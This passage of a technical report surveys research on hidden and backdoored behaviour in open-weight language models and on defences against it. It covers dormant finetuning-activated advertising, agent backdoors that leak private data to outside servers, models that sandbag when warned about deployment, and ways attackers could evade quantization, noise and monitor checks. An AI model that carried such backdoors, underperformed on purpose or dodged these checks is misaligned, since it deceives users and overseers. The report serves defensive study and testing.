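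The red teams in these exercises planted behaviours that were already active under some condition, so the results do not show whether an audit would find a behaviour that finetuning has yet to activate. There is some reason to think it would not. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two ways of comparing models on a version of Google's Gemma that assumed its users were women. Both missed the assumption, which rarely showed on the 1,000 ordinary prompts the researchers used, and a dormant behaviour would not show at all. FAB also keeps the tampered model's predictions on ordinary text close to a clean copy's, and Kocher and colleagues' method measures differences in those predictions. Internal activity might still differ, but nobody in these studies checked.

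## Testing a model by finetuning it before release

A tester can try to bring out a dormant behaviour by finetuning a copy of the model before users do. A developer can run this test before release, a repository can run it when somebody uploads a model, and a company can run it after downloading one.

### The procedure

The tester picks several ordinary datasets of different kinds, such as general instructions, programming exercises and medical questions, and several training settings that real users are likely to choose. For each combination, the tester finetunes a fresh copy of the suspect model and a fresh copy of a comparable clean model in exactly the same way. Both models take the same safety tests before and after. If *S* is the rate at which the suspect shows some behaviour and *C* is the clean model's rate, the tester attributes to the suspect only

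excess = (*S* after − *S* before) − (*C* after − *C* before).

The clean model is necessary because ordinary finetuning already weakens safeguards. Gloaguen and colleagues finetuned a clean copy of Llama-3.2-1B alongside one they had tampered with using FAB, and their figures for compliance with harmful requests show how the subtraction works:

| Finetuning data | Tampered model (%) | Clean model (%) | Excess (percentage points) |
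|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 14.2 | 13.9 | – |
| General instructions | 51.5 | 10.6 | 40.6 |
| Programming | 82.8 | 32.6 | 49.9 |
| Mathematics | 93.0 | 19.8 | 72.9 |
| Medical questions | 73.6 | 8.8 | 64.5 |

After finetuning on programming exercises, the tampered model's rate rose by 68.6 points. A tester without the clean model for comparison would attribute the whole rise to tampering, although 18.7 points of it would probably have happened without tampering.

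The clean model has to closely match the suspect. The clean 3-billion-parameter Llama from the same family became 38.3 points more compliant on the same programming data. A tester who used the 1-billion-parameter version as its reference would find an excess of 19.6 points in a model nobody had tampered with. When an uploader has altered a well-known model, testers can use the original as the reference. Outsiders have no clean version of a new model from its original developer, but they can finetune several models of similar size from other developers and check whether the suspect falls far outside their range. This would reveal only large effects.

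In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the blue team could not tell how much change from finetuning was normal. When it finetuned the models on one correct answer, the scores of innocent models sometimes rose too. Taylor and colleagues report that one harmless model gained 10 percentage points on a test of difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it wrongly. The model the team used as a clean reference gained 10 points on a reasoning test, which made the team trust the method less.

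Testers should also repeat each run, because the outcome can vary by chance. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained their tampered model to imitate another model's predictions on mathematical prompts, it advertised in 17.0% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points between runs. A single run could easily have shown almost no advertising. Testing the copy at several points during finetuning also helps, because the planted behaviour usually appeared within a few hundred steps and in some experiments had faded by the end of a much longer run.

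### How many answers to check

Suppose the tester knows what to look for, which in the advertising experiments is a mention of McDonald's. If a share *r* of answers contains one, the chance of seeing at least one in *N* answers is again 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. The table applies this formula to the rates that Gloaguen and colleagues measured on Llama-3.2-1B.

| Trial finetuning | Answers with advertising (%) | Chance of seeing it in 50 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
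|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All weights, medical questions | 43.6 | over 99.9% | 6 |
| All weights, mathematics | 26.1 | over 99.9% | 10 |
| All weights, programming | 12.7 | 99.9% | 23 |
| Adapter, medical questions | 8.8 | 99% | 33 |
| Adapter, mathematics | 3.6 | 84% | 82 |
| Adapter, programming | 0.2 | 10% | about 1,500 |

The trial in the last row did not activate the behaviour at all, because the tampered model advertised in 0.2% of its answers after finetuning and had already done so in about 0.3% before. A single mention in 1,500 answers would also be weak evidence of tampering. One of the clean models mentioned McDonald's in 0.1% of its answers after finetuning on general instructions, and at that rate a clean model has a 78% chance of at least one mention in 1,500 answers. With samples this large, the tester has to compare the number of mentions in the two models' answers.

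Trying several kinds of finetuning is therefore better than collecting more answers from one. A tester who checks 150 answers from the adapter trained on programming has a 26% chance of seeing an advertisement. Checking 50 answers from each of the three adapters raises the chance to 99.9%.

The figures also support training all the weights at the default settings, even if the tester's organisation plans to use an adapter. The trial is meant to find out whether someone tampered with the model, so the best settings are those most likely to expose tampering. An attacker could presumably design a behaviour around adapters instead, which is a reason to include at least one adapter trial. Users who have already chosen their data and settings should also test the model finetuned with them, since they will deploy that one.

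A behaviour that clean models also show takes more work to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

prompts for each model. About a dozen would be enough to separate the tampered and clean models in the programming row of the first table. If the rates were 38% and 33%, the tester would need about 1,400 for each model, and more prompts would not remove the variation between finetuning runs.

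All of this assumes that the tester knows what was planted, which is rarely true. A tester reading 50 answers would probably notice if four or five recommended the same restaurant, but might not notice a slight political bias. One option is to use the methods for comparing models on the finetuned suspect and the finetuned clean model, since the trial finetuning may have activated the behaviour.

Some behaviours, such as FAB's keyword-triggered advertising, still need a trigger after finetuning. Ordinary prompts won't reveal these either, so the tester should also run a scanner on the finetuned copy.

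### Adding noise or compressing the model

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest two substitutes for finetuning that require no training. The tester can add small random numbers to the weights or quantize the model. The table shows how often three versions of the tampered Llama-3.2-1B advertised after each change. The noise strength is the overall size of the random change to each layer.

| Version of the attack | 8-bit (%) | 4-bit (%) | Noise strength 1 (%) | Noise strength 2 (%) | Noise strength 3 (%) |
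|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full attack | 0.4 | 91.8 | 11.6 | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| Without noise in the attacker's training | 0.3 | 55.5 | 0.3 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| Without simulated finetuning | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 19.4 |

Both substitutes for finetuning, 4-bit quantization and added noise, exposed the full attack far more clearly than finetuning did. The 4-bit model included an advertisement in 91.8% of its answers, so two answers give a 99% chance of seeing one. Adding noise also worked when the attacker had left out the attack's noise training, so its success does not depend on that step.

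However, the result depends on how much the tester changes the model. Quantizing to 8 bits activated no hidden behaviour, so a tester who stopped there would have passed the model. The strongest noise activated advertising in the model made without simulated finetuning, which ordinary finetuning never did. A positive result therefore does not always mean that users would encounter the behaviour.

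These results come from one small model and one planted behaviour, with no clean model for comparison. That hardly matters for mentions of McDonald's, but it would matter in a test of refusals, because noise could damage a clean model's refusals too. An attacker who expected the test could try to train the model not to show the behaviour after 4-bit quantization, and nobody knows how well that would work. Compressing a model and asking it a few questions takes little effort, so it makes sense as a first check, but a clean result should not replace the finetuning trial.

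Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added noise to models to look for concealed ability. They reasoned that noise should make an honest model worse, but may make a sandbagging model better by disrupting whatever holds its score down. They tested each model at about 100 noise strengths, with five random patterns of noise, and divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models doing their best and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that were underperforming. In one test, Mistral Large read a note warning that the developer would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. It scored 66.6% on 30 problems without noise, and two noisy versions scored 100%.

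Most of the underperforming models had simply been instructed to answer wrongly, which can inflate the ratio. The ratio of 10.3 came from multiple-choice science questions. No score can exceed 100%, so the model must have scored below 10% without noise, whereas guessing among four options would score about 25%. Noise that reduced the model to guessing would have more than doubled its score without revealing any knowledge. The recovery of Mistral Large is better evidence because guessing does not solve mathematical problems.

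Tice and colleagues consider the improvement distinctive enough to make a clean reference model unnecessary. The later sandbagging game gives good reason to doubt this. After it ended, Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method on their two sandbagging models. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but 1.09 is also within the range that Tice and colleagues found for honest models, so it could not have shown whether a given model was sandbagging. The red team had trained these two models to underperform instead of instructing them to, which is closer to what a malicious publisher would do.

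### Finetuning a model to be harmful

Developers sometimes finetune their own models on harmful material to estimate how dangerous a determined misuser could make them. This is not a search for behaviour already planted in the models.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by finetuning it before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker who has millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while largely preserving the model's abilities. It then trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

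On OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting model beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3. Extra training in hacking raised the model's scores on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and every model failed the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the adversarially finetuned model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field.

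Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that on most of the biology tests another model already scored about as well. They had not finetuned the other models for harm, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they acknowledged that judging each release by what it adds could miss a series of releases that each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

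Finetuning a model on harmful data is a poor way to find hidden behaviour. If somebody had planted a dormant behaviour in gpt-oss that made it stop refusing after finetuning, the harmful finetuning would have masked it, because this training removes refusals from a clean model too. Trial finetuning on ordinary data works because a clean model should change much less.

Harmful finetuning is still an important test for open-weight models, since prompting alone can badly underestimate the risk. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that the worst behaviour found with any set of prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. They compare tampering to how engineers test a structure under more stress than it should ever have to bear. They note that Meta's published accounts of testing Llama 2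 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks.

### Do built-in safeguards survive?

Developers have tried to build models whose safeguards withstand later finetuning. Che and colleagues tested eight methods of "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. They applied each to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Accuracy fell from 70% to between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

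Attacks that only changed the prompt raised the scores to at most 39%. Che and colleagues raised the scores of seven of the eight models to between 57% and 71% by tampering with their weights or internal activity. Finetuning could undo the unlearning within 16 training steps. The eighth model, which used TAR, reached only 36%, but it often had trouble writing fluently, so it had much less capability left to protect.

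In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, including finetuning on harmless data. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. Every model, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, scored above 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful.

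Earlier claims of success seem to have depended on weak tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of finetuning steps, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. If a developer tries only one learning rate, a defence may appear to work because that rate was badly chosen.

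Another approach is to remove dangerous material before training. The evidence from gpt-oss is discouraging but indirect. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources when training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biological ability once both models had stopped refusing. This does not show that more thorough filtering would fail.

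Some defences, such as TAR, use much the same technique as FAB, simulating finetuning during training so that safeguards persist afterwards. Gloaguen and colleagues observe that these defences tend to break when users finetune differently from the simulation. This weakness matters less to an attacker, who can succeed even if the behaviour appears for only some users, whereas a safeguard has to survive every attempt to remove it.

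TamperBench also has lessons for testers looking for planted behaviour. If they search through many settings for the worst result, they must run the same search on the clean model, because the worst of 40 results will look bad for almost any model. They should also check that the finetuned copy is still competent. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models appeared very harmful but were probably no longer competent enough to be of much use to a criminal. The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot seemed to affect resistance to tampering in opposite directions in Llama-3 and Qwen3, which is another reason to choose a clean model from the same family as the one being tested.

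### Cost, coverage and who runs the trial

Testing with four datasets, two training methods and three repetitions takes 24 finetuning runs, or 48 if the clean model is finetuned too. This is affordable for a small model but expensive for one the size of gpt-oss-120b. A repository could avoid nearly half the runs by testing each popular base model once and reusing the results for all its derivatives. It could also quantize each upload as a first test and reserve the full trial for models that many people download. Testing with noise can also take a lot of compute, since the method used by Tice and colleagues requires about 500 evaluations per test.

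A trial covers only the kinds of finetuning that the tester tries. Taylor and colleagues found that training Oak on a single correct solution to the hacking test raised its score there by 35 percentage points, while training it on other tasks had almost no effect. A dormant behaviour could likewise appear only after specific kinds of finetuning. Even for the settings tried, if none of 50 answers shows the behaviour, the tester can conclude only that its rate is probably below 6%. The false positive rate is also unknown, because none of these studies ran the procedure on a large collection of derivatives without hidden behaviour.

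The publisher is best placed to run the trial before release, because it has the computing power and often an earlier version of the model to use as a clean reference. The trial could help an honest publisher catch sabotage by an employee or the effects of poisoned training data, but a dishonest publisher could design it so that the hidden behaviour doesn't appear. For example, the FAB model's publisher would know that the model rarely advertises after finetuning on general instructions, and could present that result as evidence of safety.

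Users should therefore give more weight to a trial by an independent tester who chooses the datasets and settings without telling the publisher in advance. Testing a closed model this way requires the developer's cooperation, but anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model once it is released. The tester should publish the settings, the clean model's results and a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, so that other users can confirm they have downloaded the same model and do not have to repeat the work.

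## Experiments with protecting the user's own finetuning

Finetuning a downloaded model on clean data sometimes overwrites hidden behaviour planted in it. However, experiments with AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools or browsing websites) show that users cannot rely on this.

### Backdoors that survive clean finetuning

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on two sets of tasks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. In WebArena, it completes tasks on websites, such as finding the details of an order. The researchers planted a backdoor that made the agents send private information to an outside server when they read something containing a trigger. The researchers then finetuned the agents on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would.

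The backdoor still worked in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks after the model was finetuned on up to 5,000 clean examples. In WebArena it worked every time, even though the clean data came from the same collection used to plant it, with the malicious examples removed. It also still worked in 100% of τ-Bench tasks when finetuning trained an adapter instead of all the weights.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded an agent for completing its tasks did no better. Three rounds raised one agent's task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The agent could leak the data and still complete the task, so the rewards did not discourage the leak.

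These backdoors were unusually strong in the finetuning tests because a quarter to a half of the data used to plant them was malicious. When Boisvert and colleagues retrained all the weights of the τ-Bench agents on clean data, they also used a tenth of the learning rate that had been used to plant the backdoor. Stronger finetuning might have removed more of the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the effect of later finetuning on agent backdoors ranged from complete erasure to full persistence, and describes earlier evidence as mixed.

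Boisvert and colleagues also tested Zhong and Raghunathan's weight-based monitor. It caught every triggered task but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. In its developers' tests, it had flagged under 1% of harmless prompts. The rate was higher here because Boisvert and colleagues had calibrated the monitor on somewhat different tasks, so it treated ordinary airline requests as abnormal. A company using it would need calibration data very close to its own traffic.

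### Dormant behaviour in agents

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) adapts FAB, the attack that simulates a user's finetuning, to agents. This version trains the model to take a safe action in each situation before finetuning and a specific harmful one afterwards. The finetuned agent might send a user's private data to a stranger or type it into a fraudulent web page.

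The experiments used four agents, each with three kinds of harm planted at once. Two of the agents called software tools, and the other two read screenshots and operated a computer. After 100 steps of ordinary finetuning, the rate of harmful actions rose from 1.0% to 98.7% in a tool-using agent built on Qwen3-4B, and from 9.6% to 87.9% in a screen-using agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B.

Harmful actions also became more common in situations the attack had not been trained on. In a separate test with other tools, the Qwen3-4B agent's rate rose from 27% to 89%. Lee and colleagues did not finetune clean agents for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this rise came from the tampering.

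### How Lookahead Defense works

A model with dormant behaviour has to behave safely at release. Lee and colleagues' method, Lookahead Defense, uses this by recording the model's safe answers before finetuning, then discouraging training updates that would make those answers less likely. The user needs neither a clean reference model nor safe answers written by someone else.

The user first builds a reference set of 50 examples, each with three parts:

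- a harmful request from a public safety test
- the downloaded model's own answer to it
- a harmless rewrite of the request, produced by the same model

For example, if the harmful request is to install software from an untrusted link, the rewrite might be to open the official download page. The rewrite helps prevent the model from refusing everything on the same subject. An example stays in the set only if the model responds differently to the two requests. For text models, the recorded answer must also be a refusal, and if the model rarely refuses, the user asks it to write a refusal. For agents, the answer only has to be a valid action, and the procedure does not check whether it is safe.

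Before each training step, the software estimates what the next update would do to the model. It then measures how likely the previewed model would be to give the recorded answers. Let *x* be a harmful request, *x̃* its rewrite and *y* the recorded answer. The method uses the losses

*ℓ*(*θ*) = −ln *P*(*y* given *x*) and *ℓ̃*(*θ*) = −ln *P*(*y* given *x̃*),

where *P* is the probability under a model with weights *θ*. A lower probability means a higher loss. If *θ*₀ is the downloaded model and *θ*′ the previewed one, the two changes of interest are

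*δ* = *ℓ*(*θ*′) − *ℓ*(*θ*₀) and *δ̃* = *ℓ̃*(*θ*₀) − *ℓ̃*(*θ*′).

*δ* is positive if the safe answer has become less likely for the harmful request. *δ̃* is positive if the same answer has become more likely for the harmless rewrite. The model then trains on

loss = task loss + *μ* × average of [max(0, *δ*) + max(0, *δ̃*)],

where *μ* sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the calculation for one invented example in which the recorded answer is a refusal.

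| Previewed update | Probability of refusing the harmful request | Probability of refusing the rewrite | *δ* | *δ̃* | Penalty before multiplying by *μ* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (downloaded model) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakens refusals | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.41 | −0.22 | 0.41 |
| Makes the model overcautious | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Preserves safe behaviour | 0.92 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0 |

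The penalty always compares the model being finetuned with the downloaded model, not with the previous training step, so it also applies to a gradual loss of safety over many small updates.

The preview approximates the real update by moving every weight by the same amount, in whichever direction would improve performance on the user's task. Calculating the real update in advance took 260 times as much computation and protected all three models compared less well, by margins that ranged from slight to considerable. Lee and colleagues attribute the approximate preview's better protection to its larger step, which makes a loss of safety easier to detect.

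### Results for text models and agents

Lee and colleagues finetuned three text models on mathematics, two tool-using agents on examples of tool use, and two screen-using agents on computer tasks. The figures below for agents are averages over two tests.

| Model | Harmful before finetuning (%) | Harmful after ordinary finetuning (%) | Harmful with Lookahead (%) | Task score, ordinary finetuning (%) | Task score, Lookahead (%) |
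|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B, text | 3.0 | 92.5 | 1.0 | 61.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, text | 0.0 | 61.5 | 1.0 | 72.5 | 74.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, text | 0.0 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, tools | 14.0 | 93.9 | 3.5 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| Granite-4.2-8B, tools | 13.2 | 90.2 | 13.0 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, screen | 23.3 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, screen | 8.3 | 64.5 | 0.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |

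The defence cut harmful text from as much as 92.5% to at most 2.0%. It cut harmful actions to at most 14.2%, and the agent with the highest rate beforehand fell from 93.9% to 3.5%. Task scores hardly changed. With the defence, the text models refused 2.0% to 7.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.8% to 4.0% after ordinary finetuning and 11.2% to 18.8% before finetuning. Lee and colleagues did not measure needless refusals separately for agents.

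The defence also worked on text models that already misbehaved at release. In models with an ordinary backdoor, the attack success rate was between 63.5% and 74.5% after ordinary finetuning and at most 6.0% with Lookahead.

Users can apply Lookahead without knowing whether anyone has tampered with their model. When a clean Qwen3-4B was finetuned on mathematics, Lookahead reduced its harmful answers from 9.5% to zero, but needless refusals rose from 3.6% to 9.6% and the mathematics score fell by about two points.

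### Rival defences

Lee and colleagues compared their method with four others on the same three text models.

| Defence | How it works | What it normally requires | Harmful answers (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Safety-mix | Adds safe answers to the training data | Safe answers | 0.0–0.5 | 20.0–56.0 |
| Lisa | Alternates between training on safe answers and on the user's task | Safe answers | 1.5–6.0 | 6.0–21.2 |
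| SafeDelta | Adjusts the weight changes after finetuning to limit the estimated loss of safety | Safe answers | 0.0–4.0 | 14.4–14.8 |
| AsFT | Restricts updates that move away from a safety-trained model | A trusted safety-trained model and its base | 19.0–87.0 | 0.4–12.8 |
| Lookahead | Penalises updates that would weaken recorded safe behaviour | Harmful requests | 1.0–2.0 | 2.0–7.6 |

The first three competing methods received the answers from Lookahead's reference set. Safety-mix shows that these answers can suppress harmful behaviour without any previewing, but the resulting model needlessly refuses many requests. AsFT had to use the tampered model as its trusted one, so its poor results apply to the case where the user has no clean model. It might do much better with a clean model.

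Lisa is Lookahead's strongest competitor. All three text models scored higher in mathematics with Lisa than with Lookahead, and the Granite agent took slightly fewer harmful actions with Lisa (10.0% against 13.0%), although its task score was 13 points lower. But finetuning a text model on three different datasets in succession left its rate of harmful answers at 1.5% with Lookahead and 23.0% with Lisa. SafeDelta worked well on the text models but barely helped most of the agents, leaving the Qwen3-4B agent's rate of harmful actions at 94.7%.

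Lookahead was the slowest of the five, at 3.16 seconds per training step, compared with 2.71 to 2.98 for the others. This is a modest slowdown for a small model.

### Choosing the harmful requests

Lookahead's main weakness is that the user has to guess in advance which kinds of harm to include. A set of dangerous requests might not protect against dormant advertising, which appears in answers to ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

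The guess may not need to be exact. For the screen-using agents, the reference set contained different kinds of harm from those in the tests. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the harmful requests with ordinary questions and answers, and the Qwen3-4B text model's harmful answers still fell from 61.5% to 5.5%. Some of the protection may therefore come from keeping the model's general behaviour close to the original. This is only one result, though, and it concerns refusals rather than a behaviour such as advertising.

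The recorded answers also have to be mostly safe. Lee and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge, and it rated as safe 92% of a text model's recorded answers, all of a tool-using agent's and 78% of a screen-using agent's. When they replaced half of the examples with harmful ones, the text model still gave harmful answers just 3.0% of the time, but the screen-using agent's harmful actions rose from 6.4% to 49.1%. Since the set has only 50 examples, it would make sense for a person to read them all before training.

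Lee and colleagues evaluated their own method, and some of their choices favour it. They chose the penalty strength for each setting after comparing results for several strengths. For the weakest screen-using agent they reported 14.2% harmful actions, but the other three strengths they tried gave between 17.8% and 28.6%. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters and no attacker who had prepared a model specifically to defeat Lookahead. Such an attacker could include the defence when simulating the user's finetuning. The large reductions make the method promising, but a test by an independent team would be much stronger evidence.

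### Removing a backdoor by pruning

A user who suspects an ordinary backdoor can also try to remove it from the model. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, DeCNIP, in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. It first searches for short strings that make the model answer harmful requests as if they were harmless. It then looks for neurons, the small computing units in a network, whose activity changes sharply when such a string is present. Finally, it greatly reduces the weights of these neurons, which make up about 0.1% of the total.

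Across five models and four kinds of backdoor, DeCNIP cut the average attack success rate with the original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5%, while finetuning on safety examples cut it to 22.6%. Safety finetuning brought the rate down to about 1% to 3% on the Gemma and Qwen models but left it above 50% on both Llama models. DeCNIP preserved about 97% of the models' performance on ordinary tasks.

The strings DeCNIP found were mostly gibberish and had no obvious connection to the planted triggers, but weakening the neurons that responded to them usually disabled the real triggers too. The search accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger, a threshold that a real defender could not calculate. All the backdoors also made models comply with harmful requests, so the results do not show whether DeCNIP would find a backdoor that makes a model leak passwords.

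*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that removing a backdoor can also weaken a model's refusals, because the internal patterns behind the two overlap. Its method edits the weights while protecting the refusal pattern, but needs information about the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training away one backdoor can greatly weaken others in the same model, which may help a defender who knows only one of several triggers.

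This kind of pruning is poorly suited to dormant behaviour that needs no trigger, because there would be no difference between triggered and ordinary prompts for DeCNIP to use.

### Repeating the safety tests

The simplest precaution is to repeat the safety tests after finetuning. Lee and colleagues finetuned a tampered and a clean Qwen3-4B text model. The tampered one then gave harmful answers to 61.5% of test requests and the clean one to 9.5%. Testing each model on about ten prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

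These tests have to cover an agent's actions as well as its words. The user can run the agent in an isolated copy of its working environment, with the tools it will have in deployment but no real data, and check what it sends and to whom. Task scores can't replace this check, since Boisvert and colleagues' agent became better at its job while still leaking data.

Repeated tests can still miss a backdoor that needs a trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed backdoored models through several stages of later training. On prompts without the trigger, the malicious output appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. At that rate, a tester who checked 1,000 answers would have only a 45% chance of seeing it at least once. After the first stage of training, the models' average benchmark scores were also within one point of a clean model's.

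## Statistical tests of whether one model was derived from another

When researchers find hidden behaviour in a base model, the makers of every product built on it need to know. Repositories let uploaders name the base model but do not require it, and *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked this information. A provenance test can find undeclared derivatives by comparing the models themselves.

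Several other defences depend on knowing the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor was much less reliable without it, and trial finetuning needs a clean reference model from the same family as the suspect model.

If the weights of both models are public, testers can compare them directly. If a company offers one of the models only through an online service, testers have to send prompts to both and compare the answers.

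### Comparing the models' answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the models' outputs. The tester sends the suspect and the candidate parent the same short, random prompts and counts how often both models produce the same next token. Prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", are useless because almost any model will complete them the same way.

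A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of descent by itself. In one benchmark, the two most similar pretrained models produced the same token for 64% of prompts. The tester therefore needs control models that perform similar tasks to the candidate parent but are not ancestors of the suspect. The test indicates descent only if the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control.

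Suppose that, over 1,000 prompts, a suspect agrees with the candidate parent on 62% and with the closest control on 48%. A simple test for the difference between two proportions gives

z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 6.3,

where 0.55 is the average of the two rates. If the suspect were equally likely to agree with both models, chance would produce a gap this large about once in six billion tests. The formula treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts. Since both come from the same 1,000 prompts, a more exact test would give a z between 4.7 and 11.8, depending on how far the two sets of agreements overlap. Even 4.7 is far above the usual threshold of about 1.6.

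Comparing the suspect with many controls increases the risk of a false positive. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which uses p-values, the probabilities of seeing gaps at least as large by chance. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. This keeps the risk of even one false positive at 5% or less.

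The 5% limit covers only luck in the choice of prompts. Two models can also agree unusually often because their developers used similar data, and adding prompts makes this resemblance easier to mistake for descent. If the rates were 50% and 48%, z would be 0.9 with 1,000 prompts, which is not significant, but 2.8 with 10,000, which is. The results show the same trade-off:

| Models tested | Prompts | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
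|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 4 billion parameters | 500 | 100 | 81 |
| 1 to 4 billion parameters | 1,000 | 99 | 86 |
| 1 to 4 billion parameters | 2,000 | 98 | 89 |
| Under 1 billion parameters | 500 | 95 | 56 |
| Under 1 billion parameters | 1,000 | 94 | 68 |
| Under 1 billion parameters | 2,000 | 92 | 77 |

Nikolić and colleagues report a precision of 90% to 95% and a recall of 80% to 90% across more than 600 models from Hugging Face, using 3,000 prompts. For these results, the test had to pick the parent from all the pretrained models in the benchmark. The task is easier when there is only one candidate parent, as when tracing the derivatives of a known compromised model, and precision was then close to 100%.

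Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls chosen at random, it fell to 55% on the larger models and to below 10% on the smaller ones, which were more varied and included specialised medical and coding models. A tester who suspects a medical model should therefore use other medical models as controls.

None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so these experiments do not show whether larger models resemble their parents as closely after finetuning.

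### Shared wrong answers

Companies can change a model's answers without finetuning it, for example by adding instructions or rearranging the prompt. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to try to make the test less sensitive to such changes.

Stemma uses multiple-choice questions that the candidate parent gets wrong in a distinctive way. A question qualifies only if the parent chooses the same wrong option when the options are reordered and prefers it by a clear margin, and if an unrelated model seldom chooses it. The tester then gives the suspect model 40 of these questions. Shared mistakes are better evidence of derivation than shared correct answers, which any competent model might give. In one example, the chatbot version of Qwen-2.5-7B made the same choice as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen3 model did so on 10.

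Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Only 98 of the pairs were related, and they came from seven families, so the detection rate could be quite different for other families.

At the same false positive rate, Nikolić and colleagues' test detected 19.4% of related pairs, but half of the parent models had received plain text while most of the suspects had received prompts in a chat format, which made their answers hard to compare. When every model received plain text, their test was slightly better than Stemma at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones (0.988 against 0.965, where 1 is perfect). Stemma still detected more related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, 89.8% against 81.6% for the best rival test. Testers using the older method should give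 both models prompts in the same format if the service allows it.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated their own method, so a test by another team would be useful. LeafBench, a shared benchmark used in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), could make such tests easier. It contains 149 model versions produced by finetuning, merging, distillation and other changes.

As with scanners, precision across a whole repository depends on how common the targets are. If 1,000 of a million models descended from a compromised one, Stemma's precision would be 8%, but with 100,000 derivatives it would be 91%. The test therefore works better for checking a short list of suspects, or the derivatives of a very popular model, than for finding a few derivatives among a million models.

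### Comparing the weights

Tests that use the weights can have far lower false positive rates. The method in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the random values that a developer assigns to the weights before training.

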